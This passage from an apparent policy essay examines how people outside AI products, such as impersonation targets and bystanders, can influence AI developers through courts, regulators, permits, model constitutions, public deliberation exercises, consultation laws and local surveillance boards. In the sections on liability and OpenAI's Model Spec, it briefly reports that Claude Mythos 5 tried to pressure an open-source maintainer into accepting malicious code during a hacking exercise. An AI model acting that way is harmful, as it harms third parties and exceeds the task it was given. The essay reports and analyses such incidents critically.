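Offlimits, the Dutch foundation that sued xAI, got its injunction faster than any regulator has finished a case about Grok.

| Measure | Start | Latest known position | Time |
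|---|---|---|---|
| Garante's order on ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | ChatGPT returned with changes on 28 April 2023 | 29 days |
| Dutch injunction against xAI | Application on 19 February 2026 | Order on 26 March 2026 | 35 days |
| Ofcom's investigation of X | January 2026 | Decision pending in October | At least nine months |
| European Commission's Grok investigation | 26 January 2026 | No findings announced by early December | More than ten months |
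| Minnesota's ban | In force on 1 August 2026 | Appeals court blocked it on 2 October | 62 days in force |
| EU ban | In force on 2 December 2026 | Most of the leading sites still online on the first day | Began eight months after the Dutch order |

The Garante was as quick as the Dutch court, so regulators are not always slower than courts. Both acted provisionally, on evidence that seemed sufficient at the time, and left the full legal dispute for later. The Commission, by contrast, is examining X's whole system for managing Grok's risks and must be able to defend its decision on appeal. A thorough decision may help more people, but it comes too late for anyone whose picture users altered in January. The bans took the longest, but they also cover companies that Offlimits never sued.

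### Permits for driverless cars

In California a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars on public roads. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

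The people at risk were bystanders, such as road workers, police officers and other drivers. The state could act without waiting for someone to be injured, find a lawyer or prove a loss. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, so the decision also affected roads where California has no authority.

A permit also changes who loses from delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that freeway rides earn a company $300,000 a day and that teaching its cars to recognise road closures would cost $6 million. After 20 days off the freeway, the company would have lost as much revenue as the repair would have cost. During a dispute over a fine, by contrast, the company keeps earning that revenue.

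Withdrawing permission can also harm bystanders. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If passengers switch to ordinary taxis, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But the cars could have a low overall crash rate and still handle road closures badly. The state also let Waymo keep operating on city streets, where its cars give more than half a million rides a week. A narrow restriction like this seems better than suspending the whole service.

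General-purpose AI models need no such permit in the United States. Three major proposals in Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

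The liability rule would fit cases like that of the open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure into accepting malicious code. He was a third party whom the model was not supposed to attack. Whether he could recover anything would depend on whether the final text covers wasted time and harassment, or only injury and financial loss. The text would also have to specify who pays when a tester such as AISI has switched off the developer's filters. If developers could be liable even then, they would have a reason to demand stricter controls before giving anyone an unfiltered model.

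### Who decides whether to enforce

Non-users can start many of these procedures but cannot control them. A regulator may drop a complaint, narrow it, or accept promises that the complainant thinks are worthless, whereas a person who sues chooses what to ask for and whether to settle.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the regulator must tell complainants within three months how their complaint is progressing or what came of it, and they can go to court if it does not deal with the complaint. The AI Act lets anyone complain, whether or not a system has affected them, but the authority has no duty to investigate or even reply (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2026, *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*). A woman who reports a nudification site under the new ban may therefore never hear back, so she would often do better to complain under the GDPR as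 well.

Enforcement also depends on staff and money. Ireland's AI Office, which should help enforce the nudification ban against the many technology companies based in Dublin, was five months old when the ban began. Europe's data protection authorities are older, but they imposed fines in only 1.3 per cent of their cases between 2018 and 2023, according to a January 2025 calculation by noyb. They can settle a complaint without a fine, but a developer that knows this figure will put p, the chance of a sanction, quite low.

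Political pressure can lower it further. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department asked in September 2026 to support X's attempt to overturn its €120 million fine in an EU court. Vergnolle describes "intense pressure" from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA. The Commission has promised to defend the fine, but unlike a foundation such as Offlimits, it must weigh trade and diplomacy. People whose pictures Grok altered have no part in trade or diplomatic talks.

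### Where the powers stop

A regulator's orders are hard to enforce against a company with no staff, assets or customers in its territory. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million for collecting images of people's faces without permission, and threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the company did not stop. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The authority then began to consider whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

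The Garante had much more leverage over OpenAI than over Clearview, because OpenAI wanted to sell ChatGPT in Italy and the rest of Europe. Clearview already had no European customers, so a European regulator couldn't threaten its sales there, even though Clearview's database contained Europeans' faces.

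## Public deliberation run by AI developers

Some developers have invited members of the public to deliberate or vote on how a model should behave, an approach known as participatory governance. No law required these exercises, so the developers or their partners chose the question and the participants, and the developers decided what to do with the answers. The same companies also publish rules on how their models should treat people outside a conversation, but they wrote most of those rules without asking those people.

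### What the rules offer outsiders

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document called a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should consider. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. If Claude negotiates a sale for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the buyer but not represent the buyer's interests.

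When a user's wishes threaten other people's wellbeing, Claude should act like a building contractor who follows the client's plans but refuses to break the safety rules that protect others. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because a public authority writes building codes and sends inspectors, whereas Anthropic writes Claude's rules itself and decides what to do about violations.

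The constitution contains only seven absolute prohibitions, including one on child sexual abuse material. Most other harms are a matter of judgment. Claude should consider how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. It should usually treat harm it causes directly as worse than harm a user commits with its help. It should also count legal and reputational damage to Anthropic as a harm.

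OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), already aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others". On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A chain of command, which does not include third parties, determines whose instructions prevail. OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers work within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

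*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. The rules that only OpenAI can override now put more emphasis on protecting private personal information, but users can now override the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the second change, although an AI model he consulted predicted that it would make no practical difference.

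A new rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. As Mowshowitz points out, the rule should cover all effects. It might not have covered Claude Mythos 5's attempt to pressure an open-source maintainer during a hacking exercise, because the pressure was a means to the model's goal, not a side effect. Better wording would not be enough, though, because AISI's replays showed that a model may attack even when it can identify the harm.

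Non-users cannot enforce either document. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as an alignment tool, not a binding statement of the company's beliefs or a source of legal liability. Non-users can still quote the rules in a complaint or to a journalist, and specific rules are easier to quote this way than a general instruction to use good judgment.

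Anthropic thanks 17 outside commenters, including philosophers, AI researchers and a Catholic bishop, for detailed feedback on its constitution. The list includes no organisation that represents authors, people targeted by impersonation or any other group of non-users. Several Claude models also commented on drafts. Anthropic promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, but does not seem to promise the same to third parties.

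*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes to the constitution, and announce publicly when it overrides either of them. This would make changes more transparent but still leave out everyone the model might harm. Anthropic also makes the rules harder to read by hiding the section on principals by default on its website, because it expects most people to find that section less interesting. Yuval Shany and his co-authors object that this assumption is "neither obvious nor explained", according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

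### A constitution by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, let about 1,000 American adults write a constitution for a model. The participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They used Polis, an online platform, to submit short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to start.

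The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes each, so a typical participant saw only a small fraction of the statements. The researchers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to apply. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. In simplified form, the score for a statement is

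G = p₁ × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that agree with it. If 90 per cent of each group agrees, the score is 0.81. If 95 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other agree, it is only 0.19, even if the first group is much larger.

The researchers then merged similar statements, reducing 275 statements to 75 principles. They also had to reword the statements for training. In constitutional AI, a model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and developers use these choices to train the final model. A statement that AI should be accessible to people with disabilities therefore became an instruction to choose the more accessible response.

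About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do instead of what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who tested them found them equally helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the public model was more likely than the other to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

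The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. The test used questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two people is bad with technology when the passage mentions only their ages. A biased model chooses the answer that fits the stereotype. The difference could matter to job applicants whom an employer screens with a chatbot, but the test was multiple-choice and didn't measure hiring decisions.

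It is hard to know which principles caused the improvement. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle in its constitution. In its own experiments, the trained model followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. If that holds more widely, models may follow the kind of principle the public preferred, about what to do, less reliably than the kind Anthropic preferred.

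*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers the process more democratic than ordinary alignment but objects that it is a form of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection by preventing a large group from outvoting a smaller one with different opinions. But it protects only minorities whose members vote alike on many statements. People targeted by impersonation probably disagree with one another about most things, so Polis would place some of them in each group.

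A representative sample would also include very few non-users who have been harmed by AI. Suppose one adult in 2,000 has been the target of a fake nude image. A random sample of 1,000 adults then has a 61 per cent chance of including none of them, and if it includes one, she has one vote among 1,000. A developer would learn from the sample what the public thinks non-users deserve, which may differ from what non-users themselves would ask for.

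The participants also disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, which is the question that matters most to third parties. Neither a statement that it should nor an opposing statement favouring individual liberty won a consensus. A method that keeps only what both groups accept leaves such conflicts to the developer.

Anthropic had not promised to use the result, and the public model was a research project. But when the company released Claude 3, a commercial model, in March 2024, it added one of the exercise's 75 principles, on respect for disability rights, to that model's constitution. Anthropic does not seem to have repeated the exercise for the current constitution.

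### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in making decisions about AI democratically. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI suggested questions, such as how far people should be able to personalise an assistant, and said the results would not bind it, at least for now.

Most of the winning teams developed ways to find agreement among the general public, but a few worked with people whom AI development often overlooks. Inclusive.AI tested voting methods with underserved groups, including people with disabilities, and Ubuntu-AI designed a platform through which African artists could be paid when their work helps to build AI. Ubuntu-AI came closest to representing non-users because it started with people who supply training data. However, the $100,000 grant to design the platform did not commit OpenAI to buying anything through it, so paying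 the artists would have remained OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI reported in January 2024 that some teams had found the people they recruited online unusually optimistic about AI and correspondingly enthusiastic about how its models behaved. This bias is a serious problem for non-users. People who avoid AI, or who have cut back on using the internet because of harassment, are less likely to answer an online invitation, and their absence makes the public look more satisfied than it is.

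*Chain of Alignment* (2024) developed one of the approaches further. Members of the American public agreed on broad objectives for how a chatbot should answer questions about mental health, and the researchers estimated that at least 96 per cent of the public supported each one. Experts then turned the objectives into specific rules. When an automated grader applied these rules, its scores closely matched human experts' judgements of how well an answer met the objectives. This division of work is sensible because participants need not know how to train a model. But an objective that almost everybody supports is unlikely to settle a conflict between a user and someone else, so the experts who write the rules may end up settling it.

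OpenAI next asked people about its own rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in early 2025 in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In August 2025 the company reported on a larger exercise called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec to find disagreements.

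The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI turned their objections into proposed amendments, adopted several, and explained why it rejected or postponed others. This record is better than those most such exercises leave, because outsiders can see which advice the company refused. OpenAI also published the data.

The public is not always more protective of non-users than a developer is. Participants were more willing than OpenAI to let models write political messages tailored to particular groups. OpenAI declined to allow this because campaigns might use it to target individuals on a large scale. The voters who would have received those messages are non-users, and OpenAI's caution may have served them better than following the participants' preference would have.

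OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes the company's aim as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". OpenAI does not seem to have run a comparable survey for the October 2026 revision, which let users override the rule on side effects. It would have been worth asking people who might be harmed by those side effects about the change.

### Meta's forums and Stanford's

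Meta has run its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called deliberative polling. The organisers survey a sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the topic in small groups and question experts, then answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so the organisers can separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news. The method is better suited than Polis to questions that people have never considered, because participants get time and information before they answer the second survey.

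The first forum on generative AI took place in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta wanted to know what principles should guide chatbots when they offer advice and how chatbots should interact with people. Most participants accepted that a chatbot could remember past conversations or behave in a human-like way, as long as users knew about it. A later forum, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, was about AI agents.

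These questions are mainly about the relationship between a product and its user. If a chatbot remembers what a woman told it about her brother's illness, her brother might object even if she consents. The participants were members of the public, and many may never have used a chatbot, but Meta did not recruit them for having been affected by its systems.

Stanford then organised a forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. In autumn 2025, about 500 people from India and the United States took part and deliberated about AI agents. They were comfortable with agents for routine tasks but more cautious about medical and financial ones, where they wanted a person to approve important steps. A university that convenes several companies is more independent than a single company that asks about its own product. It is also harder for any one company to dismiss the participants'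 caution as a rival's problem.

Having a person approve the agent's steps would not have been enough for the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted, because that person normally works for the agent's side. A forum that included maintainers could have asked whether an agent must identify itself before it submits code to a stranger's project, and whether it must leave if the stranger refuses. Neither Meta nor the companies in Stanford's forum seem to have promised to adopt the results, and there seems to be no public list of product changes that followed.

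### Asking users because they are easy to find

The largest exercise so far recruited only users. Anthropic invited people with Claude accounts to describe how they use AI and their hopes and fears about it. Nearly 81,000 took part, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* adds that they lived in 159 countries. Anthropic interviewed them about their own experience and did not ask them to deliberate or decide anything.

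A larger sample of users does not correct for leaving out non-users. Someone whose face appears in a fake picture may have no Claude account, and 81,000 users cannot tell Anthropic what she would have asked for. Some of those users are surely also affected by other people's use of AI, like the ChatGPT user whose photograph a stranger uploads, but the invitation addressed them as users. Anthropic reports that it uses findings from such research to change its products and Claude's behaviour. If so, users have a regular way to influence development decisions that non-users lack.

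| Exercise | Participants | Question | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | A research model, and later one principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Different for each of ten teams | How could the public help decide AI behaviour? | Prototypes, and a team at OpenAI to continue the work |
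| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | More than 1,000 people from 19 countries | Which answers to sensitive questions are best? | Several amendments to the Model Spec |
| Meta's first AI forum, 2023 | 1,545 people from four countries | How should chatbots advise and interact with people? | No published list of changes |
| Stanford's industry forum, 2025 | About 500 people from India and the US | What should AI agents be allowed to do? | No published list of changes |
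| Anthropic's interviews, 2026 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | What do people want and fear from AI? | Anthropic reports using such findings in general |

Except for some of OpenAI's grant projects, these exercises recruited the general public or users. None of the companies had to act on the results. Most questions were about model behaviour, the second of the five development decisions. For example, participants in Collective Constitutional AI could propose that a chatbot respect privacy, but they could not decide whether Anthropic should copy a book for training or delay a release.

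### What happens inside the companies

Delgado, Yang and colleagues found similar limits when they studied participation in AI projects more widely. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), they reviewed 80 papers on projects that involved stakeholders and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They distinguish consulting people, including them in the design, collaborating with them, and letting them own the project. Most of the projects only consulted people. Typically the designers had already decided what to build and asked participants about a narrow part of it, such as which features a model should consider or how it should weigh two kinds of error.

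Such input can still be valuable. People waiting for an organ transplant may have good reasons to prefer one way of ranking patients to another, and engineers would not discover those reasons from the data. But a bystander who thinks nobody should build the system cannot express that by choosing a weight. A developer that asks only how to build a system therefore excludes the option most against its own interests, which is not to build it.

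For *Going Public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues studied public participation in commercial AI labs through 12 interviews with practitioners and other experts. The practitioners generally believed that participation makes AI better for society, but they found it expensive and worried about exploiting the people who took part. Individual teams tried it separately, and the companies had little incentive to be open about what they did. These efforts gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

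The interviewees also struggled to decide whom to consult about a model with no particular purpose. A hospital building a tool to schedule operations can consult its patients and nurses. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to consult patients, maintainers, songwriters and nearly everyone else, which is a practical example of the problem with the all-affected principle. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), suggest working at an intermediate level, where people in one field, such as journalism or health care, agree on data and rules that many products can share. A developer could then consult impersonation targets about image editing without asking them about everything else the model does.

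In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared guidance on involving stakeholders with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents, which recommend involving stakeholders to redistribute power, anticipate risks and improve public oversight, among other aims. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that companies involved stakeholders mainly to serve customers and comply with rules. They concluded that established practices largely do not contribute to the aims in the guidance.

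A product team that interviews customers learns how to sell more. Non-users need the team to interview them too, but talking to the classmates of a customer who wants fake nudes, for example, would give it reasons to sell less. Nobody on the team has a budget for such interviews unless a law or a senior manager requires them.

### In favour of asking early

The best argument for these exercises is that they can reveal harms while a technology is still easy to change. In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in which people cannot foresee a technology's harms while it is new, and by the time they can see them, the technology has become hard to change. Asking people who have already been harmed by similar systems is one way to learn about harms early. Victims of deepfakes, for example, could have explained before December 2025 what would happen if X let anyone edit other people's photographs.

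Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays 200 such people $500 each, or $100,000 in total, to review an image tool. They have a one in ten chance of finding a missing safeguard, which would cost $200,000 to add before release and $6 million afterwards. On average the review saves 0.1 × ($6,000,000 − $200,000) = $580,000, nearly six times its cost.

This calculation assumes that someone would eventually make the developer add the safeguard. If no court, regulator or scandal would force it to, the review saves the developer nothing and might lead it to spend another $200,000. Consultation therefore appeals most to a developer when others can punish the mistakes it would prevent. A profit-minded company would consult people who might be impersonated more carefully after the Dutch order against xAI than before it, even though the order didn't require consultation.

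Some changes are so easy that a developer will make them without any threat. Adding the disability principle to Claude 3 required very little of Anthropic and may have reduced bias in a product that millions of people used. OpenAI's 2025 amendments also changed wording that it controlled. In both cases, C in the leverage formula is close to zero. An exercise that finds many such changes does good and, unlike most lawsuits, can do so before anyone is hurt.

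Deliberation can also produce a view of how to balance competing interests, which litigation lacks. A court decides whether xAI broke the law, but would not normally decide when satire of a politician becomes humiliation. A panel of politicians, satirists and people who have been targets might find a line that most of them could accept, and a developer could use it in training.

### The charge of participation-washing

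*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people to make its decision look legitimate. The objection goes back at least to 1969, when Sherry Arnstein, an American official, ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder. She classed consultation as a form of tokenism because people may be heard but have no assurance that anyone will heed them.

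Public consultation that changes nothing can leave non-users worse off than no consultation. The company can tell legislators that it has already asked the public, and a regulator with few staff may choose to investigate a company that has not done so instead. Participants whose advice is not acted on may never learn whether anyone read it, whereas objectors in a class action know that the judge has to answer them.

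This charge is more convincing against exercises that report what participants thought but not what the company then did. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, published the public constitution, so anyone can check how little of it reached Claude, and OpenAI disclosed the proposals it rejected. A company that only wanted a good reputation would have had reasons to hide both.

Publishing reasons does not give participants power. The developer can decide not to hold another exercise, and participants cannot appeal. A developer could at least promise to respond publicly to participants' recommendations by a deadline, as Meta has done for its Oversight Board's recommendations. It could also let an outside body choose the question and recruit people affected by a system, which would make it harder for the developer to ask only about things it was already willing to change.

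A company's promise to obey a vote may mean little when the company writes the terms. In 2009 Facebook, as Meta was then called, gave its users a vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to abolish the votes. About 670,000 people voted in December, and 88 per cent of them opposed the plan. Facebook had roughly a billion users, so a binding result would have required about 300 million voters. The company treated the result as advice and abolished the votes. People without accounts could not vote.

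## Consultation required by law and local bodies that can refuse

A developer can stop consulting the public whenever it likes unless the law requires it to continue. Several European and American laws on data and AI mention consultation, but most require very little. Residents have more power over some local decisions, because a city council can refuse to let the police buy a surveillance system or a company build a data centre.

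### Who has to ask whom

Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks before they use personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. Article 35(9) also requires them to seek the views of the people whose data they use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". This duty can apply to AI developers, because training a model on personal data counts as using that data, and it covers people who have no account with the company. A regulator can fine a company up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 35, but before fining it for failing to consult, the regulator would have to find that consultation was appropriate.

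Under European regulators' 2017 guidelines, an organisation that consults nobody should record its reasons, which may include keeping its business plans confidential. The guidelines suggest consultation methods such as surveys of future customers, who are not the people most likely to object. Kaminski and Malgieri call the reference to surveys "wholly disappointing and inadequate" and note that regulators do not review every assessment.

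Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system, not the developers that build it. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe whom it will affect and how it might harm those people. The Act's preamble says that deployers could involve representatives of those affected. The European Parliament had proposed a duty to consult, with an exemption for smaller companies, but the final law does not require consultation.

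An Irish public body that used AI to rank children waiting for speech therapy would probably have to make such an assessment. The body could describe the risks to the children without talking to any of their parents. If it found a serious flaw, it would still depend on the software company for a fix.

In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the assessment easier. If a deployer's data protection assessment already meets one of the obligations, the deployer can refer to it or copy the relevant part. EDRi worries that deployers will claim the older document covers everything. Data protection assessments tend to focus on security, but a waiting list can be unfair even if every record is accurate and safely stored. The duty will not apply to most systems until December 2027.

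California's rules on risk assessments took effect in January 2026. They protect "consumers", which the law defines as any resident of the state, so they cover job applicants and people in photographs as well as customers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's text (CPPA, 2026) requires a business to assess the risks before it uses personal data for certain purposes, including training facial recognition or a system that will make significant decisions about people. Staff who work on the processing must take part in the assessment. The business "may" also include affected people or advocacy groups, but it faces no consequence if it doesn't. A December 2023 draft would have required businesses that consulted no outsiders to explain why.

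The agency dropped other protections during drafting. It removed deepfakes and generative models from the kinds of training that require an assessment, to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Someone training an image generator may still need an assessment for another reason, such as using sensitive data. Businesses must still identify the negative effects on people's privacy but no longer have to document them in the report. That makes it harder for a regulator to check whether anyone considered risks such as fake nudes. The first summaries are due by April 2028, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

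Colorado law requires a state agency that intends to use facial recognition to publish a report on the possible effects, accept public comments, hold at least three community meetings and consider what people said. The same law created a task force with one seat for a representative of "disproportionately impacted communities". The task force advises on policy, so it cannot stop an agency from using a particular product.

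| Law | Who has the duty | Whom they must ask | When | If they ask nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data, including developers | Data subjects or their representatives, "where appropriate" | Before the processing | A fine is possible if consultation was appropriate |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems | No outsiders | Before first use | No penalty for leaving outsiders out |
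| California's risk assessments | Businesses, including some that train AI | Their own relevant staff | Before the processing | No penalty for leaving outsiders out |
| Colorado's facial recognition law | State agencies | The public, at three or more meetings | Before the agency uses the system | The agency breaks the law |

Only the GDPR and the Californian rules can affect what a private developer does before training. The EU's Digital Services Act may soon add to these rules for OpenAI, now that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. The Act's preamble encourages such companies to consult groups their services might affect as part of their risk assessments, for example through focus groups and round tables, but this too applies only "where appropriate".

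### What the laws leave open

Kaminski and Malgieri's catalogue compares how these and similar laws organise participation. Some refer to civil society organisations, and others to "external parties" or affected groups in general. A few single out marginalised communities. Others encourage companies to hire diverse teams, but an employee cannot represent everyone of the same background, especially while depending on the company for a salary.

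Colorado's definition of a disproportionately impacted community is unusually precise. It includes small census areas where more than 40 per cent of households have low incomes, belong to a minority or struggle with housing costs. The definition suits a dispute over neighbourhood cameras but is much less useful for people whose faces appear in fake pictures, because they live all over the state.

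Almost none of the laws explain what it means to represent a group, so the company or agency usually chooses the representatives and can easily avoid its strongest critics. If the government chose them instead, the group would still not choose its own representatives. Kaminski and Malgieri cite two non-profits, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Access Now, which recommend doing a preliminary assessment to identify who might be affected and checking throughout the process who is still missing.

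The representatives also need time and technical help, and none of the laws that Kaminski and Malgieri examined pay for either. If, to use invented figures, 300 companies each asked the same disability charity for two days' work a year, the charity would need 600 working days, or nearly three full-time employees, to answer them. Kaminski and Malgieri propose access to neutral experts and public funding, perhaps from a tax on risky technology or fines on large companies. A payment from the developer would be quicker to arrange but might make the charity less willing to object.

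Requiring good records would be much less of a burden. A 2022 bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have made companies document which recommendations they had rejected and why. Without such records, a regulator may never learn that anyone objected. Wording also affects who gets consulted. An early draft of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's influential guide to managing AI risks asked organisations to use feedback from external stakeholders. The final version refers to people outside the team that built the system, who could work for the same organisation.

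None of the laws in the catalogue require anyone to follow the advice they receive. Kaminski and Malgieri attribute this partly to an alliance between people who wanted communities to govern technology and people who preferred light regulation. Both groups could support consultation, but only the first wanted it to include a power to refuse.

### A group right to contest a system

Kaminski and Malgieri propose a group right to contest AI systems, which would go beyond consultation. The GDPR already lets individuals contest some automated decisions about them. Under the proposal, if a large enough share of the people affected contested decisions, the operator would have to reassess the system's risks, reduce them and notify the regulator. If an even larger share did, the system could be recalled. An organisation might also bring a single challenge for a whole group by showing that the system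 discriminates against the group's members or harms them in some other way. If the challenge succeeded, the operator might have to redo every decision about them.

This would give non-users much more leverage than a meeting. A developer can often withstand losing one customer, but a recall would make it lose all its customers in the territory. A challenge could also protect people who never complained.

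The threshold is the weak part. Suppose software ranks 10,000 children for therapy and a new assessment requires challenges from 5 per cent of families, or 500. If only 800 families know about the software and half of them object, there are 400 challenges and no assessment takes place. The operator would therefore benefit from keeping families uninformed. A minority may also be too small to reach the threshold. If the software fails 300 children with a rare disability, their families cannot trigger an assessment on their own, even if all of them object. Kaminski and Malgieri recognise that an absence of challenges does not show that a system is safe.

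A single challenge by an organisation avoids this problem, since it depends on evidence instead of numbers. The organisation would need access to test results, and someone would have to check that it speaks for the group, since some parents may prefer the software to a slower ranking by hand. The right would work best for people a system makes decisions about, such as patients and job applicants. A woman in a fake picture has no decision to contest, and nobody could calculate 5 per cent of the people an image generator has affected, because the total is unknown. A ban on the tool or an injunction is more useful to her.

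### Advisory boards for the police

American police forces have had community advisory boards since the 1960s, and many more appeared in the 2010s after police violence against Black people. Members advise on subjects such as body cameras and software that forecasts crime. In a 2020 national study, Julian Clark and Barry Friedman questioned the usefulness of many of these boards. Kaminski and Malgieri draw on that study to explain why the boards may be little more than a performance. Most can only advise, and many lack the money and technical knowledge to advise well.

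Choosing the members is also difficult. Phoenix has boards for twelve demographic groups, and San Francisco has one for each of its ten police districts. A district board may overlook a minority scattered across the city, but a demographic board may lead officials to assume that one member speaks for everyone of the same race or religion.

Seattle gives its advisers a more definite role. A city department needs the city council's approval before it acquires surveillance technology, and a seven-member working group assesses the technology's effect on privacy and civil liberties. At least five members must represent organisations that protect communities that have historically been surveilled disproportionately. This makes it likely that someone will raise these communities' concerns, though the council still makes the decision.

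### From a police request to a council vote

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of residents' protests against the city's plan for a surveillance centre that would include cameras in schools and public housing. The council cut the plan back in 2014, and the commission was set up afterwards. At least six of its nine members must live in the city.

Under an ordinance passed in 2018, police who want a new surveillance technology must write a report on its likely effects and a policy for its use. The commission discusses both at a public meeting and advises the council to approve, change or reject the proposal. If the commission gives no advice within 90 days, the police can take the proposal directly to the council. The council then holds a hearing. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the policy protects civil liberties, and that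 no less-intrusive alternative would work as well. The police must then report on the technology every year, and residents can sue if the city breaks the ordinance.

In 2025 Oakland's police wanted a new contract with Flock Safety, a company that sells cameras and licence plate readers. The commission opposed it, but the council approved the contract in December. In 2023 San Diego's privacy board unanimously opposed a network of streetlight cameras and plate readers, and the city council approved it anyway.

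More than 20 American cities and counties have ordinances of this kind, but there seems to be no published count of how often councils refuse a request. Outright refusals are apparently rare, but the ordinances may still deter police from asking for things they expect the council to reject. Environmental law offers some support for this. Since 1969 American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects and invite public comment. Gilman's *Democratizing AI* reports that this process can lead agencies to abandon projects likely to meet public disapproval, and can improve environmental results when agencies do it well.

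Councils can also refuse a whole category of technology. Oakland banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, so residents no longer have to fight each proposal separately. The ban does not cover private businesses. When a landlord in Brooklyn planned that year to replace tenants' keys with facial recognition without asking them first, the tenants had no council vote to rely on. According to Gilman, they protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan.

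### Permission to build a data centre

A company that wants to build a data centre often has to get the land rezoned. Planning staff examine issues like noise, traffic and water, neighbours speak at public hearings, and elected officials vote. The company cannot build without approval, so delay hurts it more than it hurts residents. The same is true when a state suspends a permit for driverless cars.

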